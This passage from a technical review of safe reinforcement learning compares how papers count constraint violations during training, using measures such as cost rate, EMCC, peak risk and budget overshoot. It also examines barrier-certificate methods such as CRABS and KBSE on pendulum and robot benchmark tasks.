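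Yang and colleagues conclude that this is possible only if the system has some form of continuity. They argue for this last step without deriving it formally. Assumptions other than Lipschitz continuity would also work. Suppose the agent knows that the pendulum's acceleration has the form a sin θ + bu, but doesn't know a and b. Two suitable measurements near the vertical would determine both numbers, and therefore the motion at every angle. The equation is continuous, but the agent can predict motion far from the vertical because it knows the equation's form. Safe exploration is much harder for an agent that knows only that the motion is smooth.

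### How much of the safe region the method found

For the double integrator, the object that moves along a line, the equations imply that 2,499 state-action pairs are safe. Yang and colleagues gave their method the exact dynamics for states within two grid steps of the centre and actions from −1 to 1, 39 pairs in all. For every other pair, the model gave the true next state and its neighbours up to two grid steps away. They set L to its true value, 1.73. The method found all the safe pairs in 8 iterations. They then varied one assumption at a time.

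| Setting | Iterations | Safe pairs found |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 8 | 100% |
| Initial predictions uncertain by 10 grid steps instead of 2 | 11 | 100% |
| Dynamics known exactly only for resting at the centre | 1 | 0.04% |
| Assumed L of 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| Assumed L of 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| Assumed L of 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |

The 0.04% is a single pair out of 2,499, in which the object rests at the centre, the action is zero, and the state does not change. The method could prove that standing still was safe, but this gave too little information about any other action. More uncertainty in the initial predictions only slowed the method down, as long as the dynamics near the centre were known exactly.

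Both 1.90 and 2.00 are cautious values of L, so neither endangers the agent. The result probably drops so suddenly between them because of the grid. Two points on a whole-number grid can be 1, 1.41 or 2 steps apart, but not any distance between 1.41 and 2. When the next state of one pair is known, L limits where the next state of a pair one step away can be. With L at 1.90, it can be at any of 9 grid points around the known one, the same as with the true value. With L at 2.00, it can be at any of 13. The extra possibilities make it harder to prove the first new pairs safe, and without those pairs the agent can't collect the data it needs to continue. The decline might be more gradual on a smoother system.

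On the gridded pendulum, the method stopped after 14 iterations with only 52% of the safe pairs. Yang and colleagues suggest that the remaining pairs may be impossible to prove safe from the data the agent can collect safely, or that the method may have missed some of them. Finding every prediction that breaks the Lipschitz condition is computationally very hard, so the method uses a faster test that doesn't remove all of them. The experiment doesn't show how much of the missing 48% each reason explains, or how the method would perform on Upright, where gravity acts on the pole differently.

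The pendulum result was also sensitive to the assumptions. When Yang and colleagues extended the region with exactly known dynamics from three grid steps to four, the method found 63% of the safe pairs. When they increased the uncertainty of the initial predictions from three grid steps to four, it found only 10%. It also found about 10% when they raised the bound on how strongly the action affects the next state from 2 to 3.

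An agent doesn't always need a region where it knows the dynamics exactly. In the unicycle task, Yang and colleagues gave the agent no such region, but it could still prove from the start that some states were safe, at the edge of the grid furthest from the obstacle. The zone grew from there for 10 iterations, until it covered nearly all the safe pairs. The method does need some set of pairs that it can prove safe before it has any data.

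### The price of zero violations

To avoid every violation, an agent needs prior knowledge, and if that knowledge is vague, it has to leave safe states unexplored. Getting this knowledge is probably harder in practice than it was in the experiments. For the double integrator and pendulum tests, Yang and colleagues built the initial model around the true dynamics, which guaranteed that it was calibrated. A developer with a real machine would have to build the model from approximate physics or existing data, and could get it wrong.

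The Lipschitz constant is a particular problem. If the assumed value is too high, the agent stops exploring early. If it is too low, the method may discard the true next state, and the proof of safety no longer holds. Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a high value and lowering it until the method finds a reasonable region, but never going below the true value, which the developer doesn't know. They also suggest estimating the constant from the steepest changes in existing data, but data that come only from a region already known to be safe may miss steeper changes outside it.

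How much reward the agent loses through caution depends on the task. In Tilt, suppose the agent knows the motor's strength only to within 10%. In the worst case, full torque contributes 5.4 instead of 6, so the agent can be sure of holding the pole only up to 0.368 radians. Staying there instead of at 0.4115 would reduce its reward by less than half a point over a 200-step episode, while a fall carries a 30-point penalty. On the double integrator with L at 2.00, the method could prove only 27 pairs safe, all close to the centre. If a designer placed a reward at position 10, the agent would never reach it, however long it trained.

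## How are violations counted?

To judge whether caution is worth the lost reward, a researcher has to know how many violations it prevents. Researchers can count violations in many ways, and a learner that has fewer violations than another by one count can have more by a different count.

Suppose two learners each train for 10 episodes of 100 steps. Learner A has one violating step in every episode, always step 50. Learner B has no violations in nine episodes, but in the other it spends steps 50 to 79 outside the safe set, a total of 30 violating steps.

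### Steps or episodes

Let $c_{e,t}$ be 1 if step t of training episode e is a violating step, and 0 otherwise. With N episodes, where episode e lasts $L_e$ steps, the numbers of violating steps V and violating episodes E are

$$V=\sum_{e=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{L_e}c_{e,t},\qquad E=\sum_{e=1}^{N}\max_{t}\,c_{e,t}.$$

Learner A has 10 violating steps spread over 10 episodes, while learner B has 30, all in one episode. B is worse than A when violations are counted by step, but better when they are counted by episode.

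Whether it is better to count violating steps or violating episodes depends on how the harm arises. If a drone hits a wall, the first violating step does most of the damage, so the number of violating episodes is a better measure of harm. If a motor overheats, every further step adds to the damage, so the number of violating steps is better. Neither count gives the number of incidents, because 30 violating steps could belong to one incident or to 30, and an episode is counted once however many violating steps or incidents it contains.

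The software that records violations can also change the count. Safety Gym, the suite by Ray and colleagues, can set a step's total cost to either the sum of the costs from all hazards or 1 if any hazard was involved. Its benchmark tasks use the second option, so a robot that touches two hazards at once adds only one to the count. In Tomilin and colleagues' CRAX tasks where deeper intrusions cost more, a total cost of 25 could come from a few deep intrusions or many shallow ones.

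In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) trained agents in a survival game, Craftax, and in one task treated each killing of a harmless creature as a violation. The game's achievement flags record only the first kill of each type of creature in an episode, so an agent that killed twenty cows would have had the same violation count as an agent that killed one. Singh and colleagues instead compared the creatures alive before and after each step, and counted two deaths in one step as two violations.

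### Cost per step over all of training

To compare training runs of different lengths, Ray and colleagues recommend the *cost rate*, the sum of all costs during training divided by the total number of steps:

$$\rho_c=\frac{\sum_{e}\sum_{t}c_{e,t}}{\sum_{e}L_e}.$$

The average cost per training step is 0.01 for A and 0.03 for B. Multiplying this by the average episode length gives the average cost of a training episode, which is 1 for A and 3 for B. Both averages are within the budget of 5 per episode.

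Ray and colleagues call their choice of a rate over a total "potentially controversial" and acknowledge two weaknesses. First, a long run can average away early harm. If an agent has 1,000 violating steps in its first 100,000 steps and none afterwards, its cost rate falls from 0.01 at that point to 0.0001 after 10 million steps, although the damage remains. Second, a steady cost and one that swings between very high and very low can have the same rate. Ray and colleagues consider the swings worse because they are a sign of unstable training.

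The cost rate contains information that the final policy's cost doesn't. Ray and colleagues compared two Lagrangian methods, averaging over 18 tasks and expressing each result as a fraction of the value for an algorithm that ignores cost. TRPO-Lagrangian's final policy exceeded the budget by slightly less than PPO-Lagrangian's (0.018 against 0.026), but its cost rate over the whole of training was higher (0.265 against 0.245). With three runs per task, differences this small may be noise, but a method can do better on one measure and worse on the other.

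### How the total grows

Theoretical papers often bound the growth of the total instead of predicting its size. Let V(T) be the number of violations in the first T steps. Growth is *sublinear* if

$$\frac{V(T)}{T}\to 0\quad\text{as }T\to\infty,$$

so that violations become ever rarer as training continues. Homanga Bharadhwaj and colleagues proved a bound of this kind in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020), for a method that lowers its permitted chance of failure over time. Their bound grows with the square root of T. If the actual total grows at that rate, training for four times as long doubles the number of violations and halves the average rate.

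A growth bound is little help in judging a training run of fixed length. Suppose one agent drops the pole in each of its first 300 episodes and never again, while another drops it once in every 1,000 episodes forever. The first agent's total grows sublinearly and the second's grows linearly. But after 10,000 episodes, the first agent has dropped the pole 300 times and the second 10 times, and the second agent's total doesn't reach 300 until episode 300,000.

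### Return against total violations

An agent that never tries anything can score zero on all these measures. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) therefore plots the current policy's return, meaning its total reward in an episode, against the number of violations so far. One method is better than another if its curve is higher at the same number of violations. A developer willing to break 100 robots could read off how well each method would be performing by that point.

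Thomas and colleagues used four simulated robots that are rewarded for moving forward. A violation is a fall or, for one robot, its head touching the ground. A violation ends the episode, so each episode can add at most one to the total. For three of the robots, the standard task also pays a constant bonus for every step the robot stays up. The researchers removed this bonus because it would have made safety part of the reward.

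A plot of performance against violations does not show training time. Two methods can have the same curve even if one needs ten times as many steps, which matters if steps on a real machine are slow or expensive. Averaging several runs is also awkward, because at 500 violations one run may still be learning while another may have finished training without reaching 500.

### Long runs and bad episodes

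Eckel and colleagues argue that one long stay outside the safe set is more harmful than several brief crossings. They also argue that brief crossings teach the agent more, because they show it where the boundary is. Their measure, *expected maximum consecutive cost steps* (EMCC), is based on the longest unbroken run of violating steps in each episode:

$$\mathrm{EMCC}=\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\max_{\tau\in D}\frac{d_\tau}{l_\tau}\Big].$$

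Here $d_\tau$ is the length of the longest run in episode τ, and $l_\tau$ is the length of the episode. D is a *rollout*, the batch of episodes that the agent collects between two policy updates. The measure takes the worst episode in each rollout and averages over rollouts.

If every rollout is a single episode, the mean longest run is 1 step for A and 3 steps for B. B's mean comes from averaging one run of 30 steps with nine zeros. Dividing by the episode length gives an EMCC of 0.01 for A and 0.03 for B. EMCC doesn't depend on the number of runs, so an agent that spent half its time outside the safe set by violating the limit at every second step would also have a longest run of 1.

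EMCC also depends on rollout size. If B collects all ten episodes in one rollout, its EMCC is 0.30 instead of 0.03, though its behaviour hasn't changed. A's stays at 0.01.

This affects some of the comparisons that Eckel and colleagues make. In a task where a robot has to move in a circle, TRPO-Lagrangian had an EMCC of 0.77 in the middle third of training and SAC-Lagrangian had 0.26. But over the whole of training, SAC-Lagrangian had about twice the cost rate, 0.33 against 0.17. Eckel and colleagues take this as evidence that the cost rate misses dangerous exploration. However, TRPO-Lagrangian collected 20 episodes per rollout and SAC-Lagrangian only one, and the published figures average only the worst tenth of rollouts. If episodes vary independently, that compares roughly the worst 1 in 200 episodes of TRPO-Lagrangian with the worst 1 in 10 of SAC-Lagrangian. Comparing TRPO-Lagrangian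 with another method, CPO, is fairer because CPO also collected 20 episodes per rollout. CPO's EMCC was 0.35, so rollout size can't explain all of TRPO-Lagrangian's high score.

Singh and colleagues avoid the problem by averaging violations over the worst tenth of all episodes, however the agent collected them. In the two-learner example, the worst tenth is one episode for each learner, with 1 violating step for A and 30 for B. They applied the measure to agents that had finished training, but it works equally well for training episodes. In their experiments, four training methods offered the same trade-off between average reward and average violation rate. Among agents with equal average rewards, however, one method averaged 1.04 violations over its worst tenth of episodes and another averaged 2.20, a difference that an average over all episodes could not reveal.

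### The worst stretch of training

Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, looks for bursts of violations that may extend over several episodes. The measure is the highest violation rate in any window of W consecutive steps:

$$\text{PeakRisk}=\max_{t}\frac{1}{W}\sum_{k=t-W+1}^{t}v_k,$$

where $v_k$ is 1 if step k of training is a violating step. With a window of 100 steps, the peak is 0.01 for A and 0.30 for B. With a window of 1,000 steps, which covers their entire training, the peaks are 0.01 and 0.03, the same as the cost rates. A peak rate therefore means little without the window size. It also ignores everything outside the worst window, so one burst and ten equally bad bursts get the same score.

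Tomashevskiy used a window of 1,000 steps in training runs of 20,000 steps. The agent drove a simulated car that had to merge into traffic as conditions kept changing. The unmodified learning algorithm had a peak violation rate of 0.084, or 84 violating steps in its worst 1,000.

The paper also gives the average violation rate in the 1,000 steps after each change in traffic. In any one run, an average over windows of 1,000 steps can't exceed the rate in the worst such window. Yet the published average is higher than the published peak for two of the four variants, in one case 0.051 against 0.0335. Tomashevskiy must have used different windows or different data for the two measures, or the figures contain an error. The definition of peak rate is still useful, but the paper's rankings are not reliable evidence about which variant was safest.

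### Exceeding a budget

If a method has a cost budget, a researcher can count only the cost above it. Tomilin and colleagues define *cumulative violation* as

$$\text{CumViol}=\frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\big(\hat C(t)-d,\,0\big)\,dt,$$

where d is the budget, training runs from step $T_0$ to step $T_1$, and $\hat C(t)$ is the evaluated cost per episode of the policy the agent has after t steps. The result is the average overshoot as a fraction of the budget. A value of 0.5 means that the average excess over training was half the budget.

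If the budget is 5 violating steps per episode, learner A never exceeds it and scores 0. Learner B exceeds it by 25 steps in one episode. That excess is five times the budget, so B's average over ten episodes is 0.5. A learner with exactly 5 violating steps in every episode would have 50 in total, more than A and B together, and would still score 0. Ray and colleagues rejected measures of this type because the same total cost usually means the same risk, whether or not it falls within a budget.

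Averaging can also hide an overshoot. B's average cost over ten episodes is 3, so its score falls from 0.5 to 0 if a researcher averages the episodes' costs before comparing them with the budget. Tomilin and colleagues use the policy's evaluated cost, so their measure may miss single bad episodes. It also describes how successive policies perform in evaluation, not what the agent did while learning.

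The measure still showed a lot that final costs did not. Tomilin and colleagues applied it to four methods at the easiest level of their eight tasks, with ten runs each. In one task, Humanoid Velocity, a simulated humanoid must move forward at no more than 1.41 metres per second. All four methods ended training within the budget of 25, but three had exceeded it along the way. For one of these, P3O, the average excess was larger than the budget itself. Only FOCOPS stayed within the budget throughout, and it barely learned the task.

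At least one method exceeded the budget on six of the eight tasks, and P3O had the largest overshoot on five of those six. P3O also learned faster than both Lagrangian methods, PPOLag and PPOPID, on five of the eight tasks. PPOLag and PPOPID ended training with similar results, but PPOPID had the smaller overshoot wherever either of them exceeded the budget. PPOPID's designers meant to reduce overshoot by making the penalty respond more quickly to changes in cost.

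Humanoid Height and Walker Pathway were the two tasks where no method exceeded the budget, but even an algorithm that ignored cost ended training within the budget on both. The limit was too loose to matter, so the zeros on these tasks are not evidence of careful learning. A violation measure is therefore easier to interpret when the paper also reports the result for an unconstrained algorithm.

### How often and for how long

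Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, use three measures of how a method behaves when it goes over budget. They divide training into epochs of 20,000 steps and call an epoch a violation if its average cost per episode is above the budget. *Violation frequency* is the fraction of epochs in which this happens:

$$\text{VF}=\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k\in K}\mathbf{1}[C_k>d],$$

where $C_k$ is the average cost per episode in epoch k, and K is the set of epochs after the first 30% of training. *Time to safety* is the average number of epochs from the start of a violation until the cost is back within the budget. The third measure, *reward preservation*, divides the return after the recovery by the return before it.

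A violation in this sense is different from a violating step. If an epoch contains 20 episodes of 1,000 steps and the budget is 25, the agent can take 500 violating steps in one episode without the epoch counting as a violation.

Leaving out the first 30% of training is a more serious limitation. In Belouadah and colleagues' experiments, this excludes the first 3 million of 10 million steps. Eckel and colleagues found that the longest runs of violating steps usually came early in training for methods that, like CSPO, learn only from their newest data. Violation frequency is a reasonable measure of whether a method keeps returning to unsafe behaviour once it has had time to learn, but not of how much harm it would do over all of training.

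Time to safety has to be read together with the number of violations. On a humanoid task, a method called APPO recovered faster than one called CUP, in an average of 4.2 epochs rather than 6.3, but APPO was over budget in about 135 epochs and CUP in only 36. The definition of time to safety also doesn't cover a violation that continues until training ends, so a method that never recovers needs separate treatment. Even 4.2 epochs is about 84,000 steps, which would be a long time on a real robot.

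### When a violation ends the episode

All these numbers also depend on whether the task continues after a violation. The table gives the two learners' scores in both cases, assuming that they otherwise behave the same way.

| Measure | A, episode continues | B, episode continues | A, episode stops | B, episode stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violating steps | 10 | 30 | 10 | 1 |
| Violating episodes | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
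| Cost rate | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Mean longest run, in steps | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Mean violating steps in worst tenth of episodes | 1 | 30 | 1 | 1 |
| Peak rate in a 100-step window | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Mean relative overshoot, budget of 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

A scores better on every measure except violating episodes if episodes continue after a violation, but B is at least as good on every measure if they stop at the first one. Stopping also makes the overshoot useless for any budget of 1 or more, because an episode can't then contain more than one violating step.

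Episodes end at a violation in the tasks used by Thomas and colleagues and in the pendulum and cart tasks of Luo and Ma. In many tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, the episode continues after a violation. The reported "number of violations" is a count of failed episodes in the first group and usually a count of steps with a violation in the second, so the two are not comparable.

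Episodes can also end early for reasons unrelated to the safety limit. Eckel and colleagues trained a one-legged hopping robot that incurs a cost for moving too fast. In the first third of training, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost per episode than another method, SAC-LB, but its episodes were also much shorter, which left less time to accumulate cost. Eckel and colleagues argue that EMCC corrects for this by dividing by episode length, and TRPO-Lagrangian did have the higher EMCC, 0.85 against 0.76.

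Dividing the number of violating steps by the episode length causes trouble when a violation ends the episode. A robot that falls at step 5 scores 1/5 and one that falls at step 500 scores 1/500, although each had a single violating step. For such tasks, the number of violating episodes is simpler and more informative, provided the paper also gives the total number of episodes.

### Is there a standard?

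When Ray and colleagues published Safety Gym in 2019, researchers had no agreed way to compare safety during training. Some looked at plots of cost and preferred the method with fewer or smaller spikes above the limit, while others counted how often the agent entered an undesired state. Ray and colleagues recommended reporting the final policy's return and cost, along with the cost rate over all of training.

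They also suggested rules for ranking methods. Any agent whose final policy exceeds the budget ranks below every agent whose final policy meets it. Among those that meet it, one agent beats another if it is better on return or cost rate and no worse on the other. An agent that meets the budget after thousands of training violations therefore ranks above one that had almost none but ends slightly over budget. This ranking makes sense only if training takes place in a simulator.

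Later suites adopted only part of the recommendation. In their 2024 review, Eckel and colleagues found that benchmarks generally measured safety by the cost of the trained policy. They list a cost rate for training only for Safety Gym and a later suite called GUARD, and not for Safety-Gymnasium, which Tomilin and colleagues describe as the most widely used benchmark for safe control of simulated robots. Tomilin and colleagues also cite SafeOR-Gym, a 2025 suite of operations research problems, as an example of the usual practice of limiting expected total cost. Such a limit doesn't by itself require anyone to report what happened during training.

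Papers from 2026 differ widely in what they report:

- Tomilin and colleagues base their main comparison on the final policy, which they test over 128 episodes. They give the overshoot during training in an appendix, for four of the seven safety methods they tested.
- Belouadah and colleagues average return and cost over the last 100 of 500 epochs in their main table, and report recovery from violations separately. They ran their experiments in OmniSafe, a shared library of safe learning algorithms, and also plot the average cost in every epoch.
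- Singh and colleagues count violations only after training.
- Tomashevskiy counts them only during training, but doesn't give a full account of how well the agents performed the task.

Researchers have a published recommendation, but no standard that they consistently follow. Even the budget can vary within a paper. Eckel and colleagues, for example, set it at 25 for their robot tasks but 5 for Circle2D.

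Publishing the underlying record would help more than agreeing on a single measure, because different kinds of harm call for different measures. If a paper gave the length of every training episode and its number of violating steps, readers could calculate the total violating steps, violating episodes, cost rate, worst tenth of episodes, and overshoot for any budget. Calculating the longest run of violations and the peak rate requires a record of every step, but that takes only one bit per step. For a CRAX training run of 500 million steps, the full record would be about 63 megabytes before compression.

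## What do published comparisons report?

Luo and Ma compared their method, CRABS (Co-trained Barrier Certificate for Safe RL), with four existing methods on the tasks Upright, Tilt, Move and Swing. CRABS finished training on all four without a violation. Each of the other methods had at least 80 violating episodes on the pendulum, and some had several hundred on harder tasks.

### What a barrier certificate is

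A *barrier certificate* is a function h that gives every state a number. The states where h is zero or higher make up the *certified region*. For a given policy π, the function has to meet three conditions:

1. The starting state is in the region, so $h(s_0)\ge 0$.
2. No ruled-out state is in the region, so $h(s)<0$ for all of them.
3. From any state in the region, the policy's action leads to another state in the region.

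An agent that doesn't know the true dynamics has to use a dynamics model, which gives a set $\hat T(s,a)$ of possible next states. The third condition then becomes

$$h(s)\ge 0\;\Rightarrow\;\min_{s'\in\hat T(s,\pi(s))}h(s')\ge 0 .$$

If the model is calibrated, these conditions guarantee safety, because the system starts in the region, every step keeps it there, and the region contains no ruled-out state. Checking only one step ahead each time is therefore enough to keep the system safe at every later step.

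The third condition is harder to meet than the first two. For the pendulum, h = 1.5 − |θ| meets the first two because it is positive inside the angle limit and negative outside it, but it fails the third because it ignores speed. If the pole is at 1.4 radians and falling outward at 3 radians per second, h is still positive at 0.1, yet one simulator step later the pole is outside the limit at about 1.57 radians, even with full torque against the fall. A valid certificate has to exclude every irrecoverable state, including those many steps from a violation.

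Control engineers often work out such functions by hand from the equations of motion. Luo and Ma train a neural network instead, and write the first two conditions into its formula:

$$h(s)=1-\log\!\big(1+e^{f(s)-f(s_0)}\big)-B(s).$$

Here f is the neural network, and B is a fixed penalty that is close to 0 inside the limits and above 1 outside them. At the starting state the logarithm is log 2, or about 0.69, so h is about 0.31 whatever the network has learned. At a ruled-out state, B alone makes h negative. Training therefore only has to satisfy the third condition.

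The printed construction contains a small error. For the pendulum, the penalty is 100(|θ|/1.5 − 1) beyond the limit and zero inside it. Luo and Ma state that it equals 1 at the limit, but it equals 0 there and reaches 1 only at 1.515 radians. The formula therefore doesn't guarantee the second condition between 1.5 and 1.515 radians, a range slightly less than one degree wide. The error had no visible effect because the agent never crossed the limit in their runs.

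### Searching for states that break the certificate

The third condition has to hold at every state in the region, and there are infinitely many. Instead of dividing the state space into small cells, CRABS searches for the states where the condition fails worst and adjusts the network to repair them. It measures the failure at a state s by

$$U(s)=\max_{s'\in\hat T(s,\pi(s))}-h(s'),$$

which is positive if any predicted next state lies outside the region. Training tries to push the largest value of U in the region down to zero or below.

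To find the worst states, CRABS keeps 10,000 candidates. At each step, it moves them in the direction that increases U, with random noise added, and accepts or rejects each move by a probabilistic rule. If a candidate leaves the region, the method pushes it back. Luo and Ma chose this procedure, the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, over plain hill climbing because many climbs would end at the same state. The noise keeps the candidates spread over several weak points. The search doesn't have to restart after every update because the network changes only slightly.

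A search that finds no failure doesn't prove that there is none, and Luo and Ma state that they do not aim for a formal guarantee. Their dynamics model is also only roughly calibrated. It consists of five neural networks, and the set of possible next states is their five predictions, which will almost never include the exact next state. The method depends on the predictions spreading apart where data are scarce, so that the certificate excludes states where the outcome is uncertain.

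### The fallback policy and the training loop

Following the certified policy exactly would give the agent nearly the same data in every episode, so at each step it draws 100 noisy versions of the policy's action and looks for one whose predicted next states are all in the certified region. If it finds none, it takes the policy's own action, which should keep it in the region by the third condition. Luo and Ma call the certified policy the *safeguard* in this role. The noisy actions are variations on the safeguard's action rather than arbitrary ones because an agent that constantly fell back on the safeguard would learn little.

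CRABS starts from a policy that is already safe but earns little reward. It then repeats four steps:

1. Collect new episodes, using the safeguard where necessary.
2. Retrain the five dynamics networks on all the data so far.
3. Train a certificate for the current policy.
4. Change the policy to earn more reward, and correct it at the worst states found by the search so that the certificate still holds.

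The certified region can grow in two ways. First, the training objective in step 3 penalizes the new h wherever it is lower than the old one. If that penalty reaches zero, the new region contains all of the old one. Second, as the dynamics networks improve, their predictions agree more closely. This leaves fewer possible next states to rule out, so more states satisfy the third condition. On Move, Luo and Ma's plots show the region expanding from round to round as the networks come to agree over a wider range of states.

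### Results on the four pole tasks

Luo and Ma ran CRABS against these baselines:

- *SAC* (soft actor-critic) is a general-purpose learning algorithm with no separate safety mechanism. It learned to avoid violations only through their effect on its total reward.
- *CPO* (constrained policy optimization) limits how far each update can change the policy and tries to keep the expected cost within a budget.
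- *Recovery RL* switches to a second policy when the estimated risk of an action is high.
- *SQRL* learns about risk in an easier setting and then fine-tunes its policy in a harder one.

SAC and CPO received a safe starting policy, and Recovery RL and SQRL received existing data whose violations did not count towards their totals.

| Method | Violating episodes | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| CRABS | None on any task | Reasonable on all four tasks, with the fastest early learning |
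| SAC | Similar to Recovery RL and SQRL on Upright, Tilt and Move; fewer than either on Swing | Highest on Move and Swing |
| Recovery RL | More than SAC or SQRL on Swing | Learned Move faster than SAC; failed to learn Swing |
| SQRL | More than SAC but fewer than Recovery RL on Swing | Learned Move faster than SAC; failed to learn Swing |
| CPO | Many; they became rare in some runs but continued to the end in others | Never reached a reasonable level |

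Luo and Ma show most of their counts as curves, without a table of final values. The vertical axes on the plots are marked up to 200 violating episodes for Upright, 300 for Tilt, 400 for Move and 600 for Swing, which indicates only the approximate range of the baselines' counts.

A larger penalty would not have brought SAC's violations close to zero. Luo and Ma tried penalties of 3, 10, 30 and 100 on Move and Swing. With a penalty of 100, SAC had around 167 violations, slightly fewer than with 30, but its total reward could still be very low (below 2) after a million steps. Episodes in these tasks last at most 1,000 steps, so SAC trained for at least 1,000 episodes and had a violation in up to about a sixth of them.

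Some of the baselines' difficulties had little to do with safety. CPO collects a batch of data before each update, and its standard code uses 50,000 steps per batch. On the pendulum, the policy would not change until after at least 250 episodes. Luo and Ma cut the batch to 5,000 or 1,000 steps, but CPO still learned slowly. Recovery RL and SQRL used a fixed setting for the randomness of their actions, while Luo and Ma's version of SAC adjusted it during training. Luo and Ma suspect this is why SAC did better. On Swing, Recovery RL eventually explored states with returns of 15 to 20 and had few further violations after about 400 episodes, but its final policy did not earn a high reward.

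The comparison is good evidence that an agent can learn these tasks without violations and that the four baselines, as Luo and Ma ran them, could not. It is weaker evidence that the barrier certificate made the difference, because CRABS also has a dynamics model, and none of the baselines, as the paper describes them, predicts the next state. Testing a second method with the same model but a different way of choosing safe actions would have separated the effect of the certificate from that of the model.

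The closest thing to such a test is a variant of CRABS that uses a handcrafted function instead of a learned certificate. It earned little reward and had many violations. Luo and Ma suggest two reasons. The extra training at worst-case states may have interfered with improving the policy, and the safeguard sometimes had no action that would keep the system in the region. Their handcrafted function described a subset of the safe set but did not necessarily meet the third condition, so it could include irrecoverable states, as 1.5 − |θ| does.

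The result shows that a cautious-looking region is not enough, even with the rest of CRABS in place. A person may still be able to write a valid certificate. For a pendulum with known gravity and motor strength, a short energy calculation gives the border of the viable states. CRABS is useful when those quantities are unknown or the system is too complicated for such a calculation.

### An outside attempt to use CRABS

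*Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a class project by Chen and Flannery, repeated part of Luo and Ma's work. On the cart with a pole, they checked the preliminary SAC training that produces the safe starting policy and found that the number of violations levelled off after about 2,000 steps. They describe Luo and Ma's procedure as 10,000 steps of training with a check every 1,000, but Luo and Ma's paper gives 100,000 steps with a check every 10,000.

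This supports one part of the original experiment, that SAC can quickly find a safe starting policy for the cart. But Chen and Flannery report no violation counts for CRABS itself on the original tasks, and they did not rerun SQRL, Recovery RL or CPO, so their project neither confirms nor contradicts the baseline numbers. They spent most of their effort on two larger systems, a double pendulum and a hopping robot. In their first few attempts on both, the agent unlearned its safe starting policy. They had time for only a few full runs and drew no firm conclusion.

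### Thousands of violations on a pendulum

Majumdar and colleagues also learn a barrier during training, but theirs allows some violations. Their method, *kernel-based safe exploration* (KBSE), uses a function B that is low at the starting state and high at ruled-out states, the reverse of Luo and Ma's convention. Suppose B is at most η at the start and at least ν at every ruled-out state, and its expected value rises by no more than c per step. Then the probability of reaching a ruled-out state within T steps is at most

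$$\frac{\eta+cT}{\nu}.$$

For example, with η = 0, ν = 1 and c = 0.001, a 200-step episode has at most a 20% chance of a violation. The designers can accept this risk when no policy is completely safe.

KBSE estimates the expected change in B from stored transitions, giving more weight to those with similar starting states and actions. It builds B by labelling stored states as safe or unsafe and fitting a smooth function to the labels. If every stored state were safe, there would be no unsafe examples to fit. CRABS avoids this problem because its formula includes the limit from the start.

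Majumdar and colleagues report the number of violations for KBSE on seven tasks. The share of steps in the table is that number divided by the length of training. The last column is a lower bound on the probability that the final policy avoids ruled-out states for a whole episode.

| Task | Training steps | Violations | Share of steps | Point in training by which 90% had occurred | Safety probability |
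|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 50,000 | 4,211 | 8.4% | 82% | 0.643 |
| MountainCar | 50,000 | 342 | 0.7% | 82% | 0.572 |
| Inverted pendulum on a cart | 200,000 | 24 | 0.01% | 7% | 0.972 |
| Hopper | 600,000 | 5,250 | 0.9% | 69% | 0.958 |
| Walker | 600,000 | 7,289 | 1.2% | 27% | 0.915 |
| Ant | 600,000 | 105,113 | 17.5% | 53% | 0.729 |
| Humanoid | 1,000,000 | 923 | 0.09% | 21% | 0.872 |

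The violations in these numbers could be risky actions that the algorithm caught in time, or steps on which the system had already crossed the limit. The first reading fits the paper's abstract, which describes an algorithm that uses the barrier to identify violations and then replaces the unsafe action. But the printed algorithm looks for a corrected action only if the current state is already in the ruled-out set, which fits the second reading.

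The pendulum results also fit this reading. Ninety per cent of the violations occurred in the first 82% of training. The other 421 or so occurred in the last 9,200 steps, a rate of 4.6% of steps. In tests, the final policy had an average cost of 7.8 per 200-step episode. If each violating step has a cost of 1, the policy violated the constraint on 3.9% of steps, close to the rate at the end of training.

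Majumdar and colleagues take the 90% figures as a sign that violations fall significantly late in training. They clearly do on the inverted pendulum, where about 22 of the 24 violations occurred in the first 14,100 steps. The fall is modest on the pendulum and MountainCar, where 90% of violations had occurred by 82% of the way through training. Evenly spread violations would have reached that share at the 90% point, so the late rate was still about half the earlier one.

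The 4,211 violations are individual steps, so they can't be compared with Luo and Ma's count of 80 or more, which is a count of episodes. KBSE trained for 250 pendulum episodes, and the violating steps could have occurred in anywhere from 22 to all 250 of them.

The paper also gives no training violations for its baselines, four Lagrangian methods. Majumdar and colleagues consider the measure inapplicable to them because the baselines' formulation does not allow for a permitted amount of violation. This is a poor reason to omit the counts, because whether a state is ruled out doesn't depend on the algorithm that reached it, and the paper does report the baselines' safety costs in tests. Without their training counts, a reader can't tell whether 4,211 is an improvement.

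KBSE showed no advantage in the tests on the two smallest tasks. On the pendulum, it had the lowest average reward of the five methods, −164.7, and the second-highest cost. A Lagrangian version of SAC did better on both measures, with a reward of −120.2 and a cost of 4.2. On MountainCar, KBSE had the highest cost, 18.2, compared with 12.0 and 12.8 for the two baselines that reached a similar reward. The other two baselines had no cost but earned almost no reward. On the inverted pendulum, KBSE matched the best baselines, with full reward and no cost.

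For the hopper, a one-legged robot, Majumdar and colleagues report 5,250 violations in their main results and 3,745 in a further experiment in an appendix, under what appear to be the same limits. In the appendix, the count depended strongly on the minimum permitted height. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.75 metres reduced the violations from 3,745 to 2,155, and at 0.70 metres there were none.

### Other small systems

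Several other studies compare violations during training, using their own pendulum, cart and grid tasks. Their results therefore can't be used to check Luo and Ma's baseline counts, but they can show whether the same pattern appears elsewhere.

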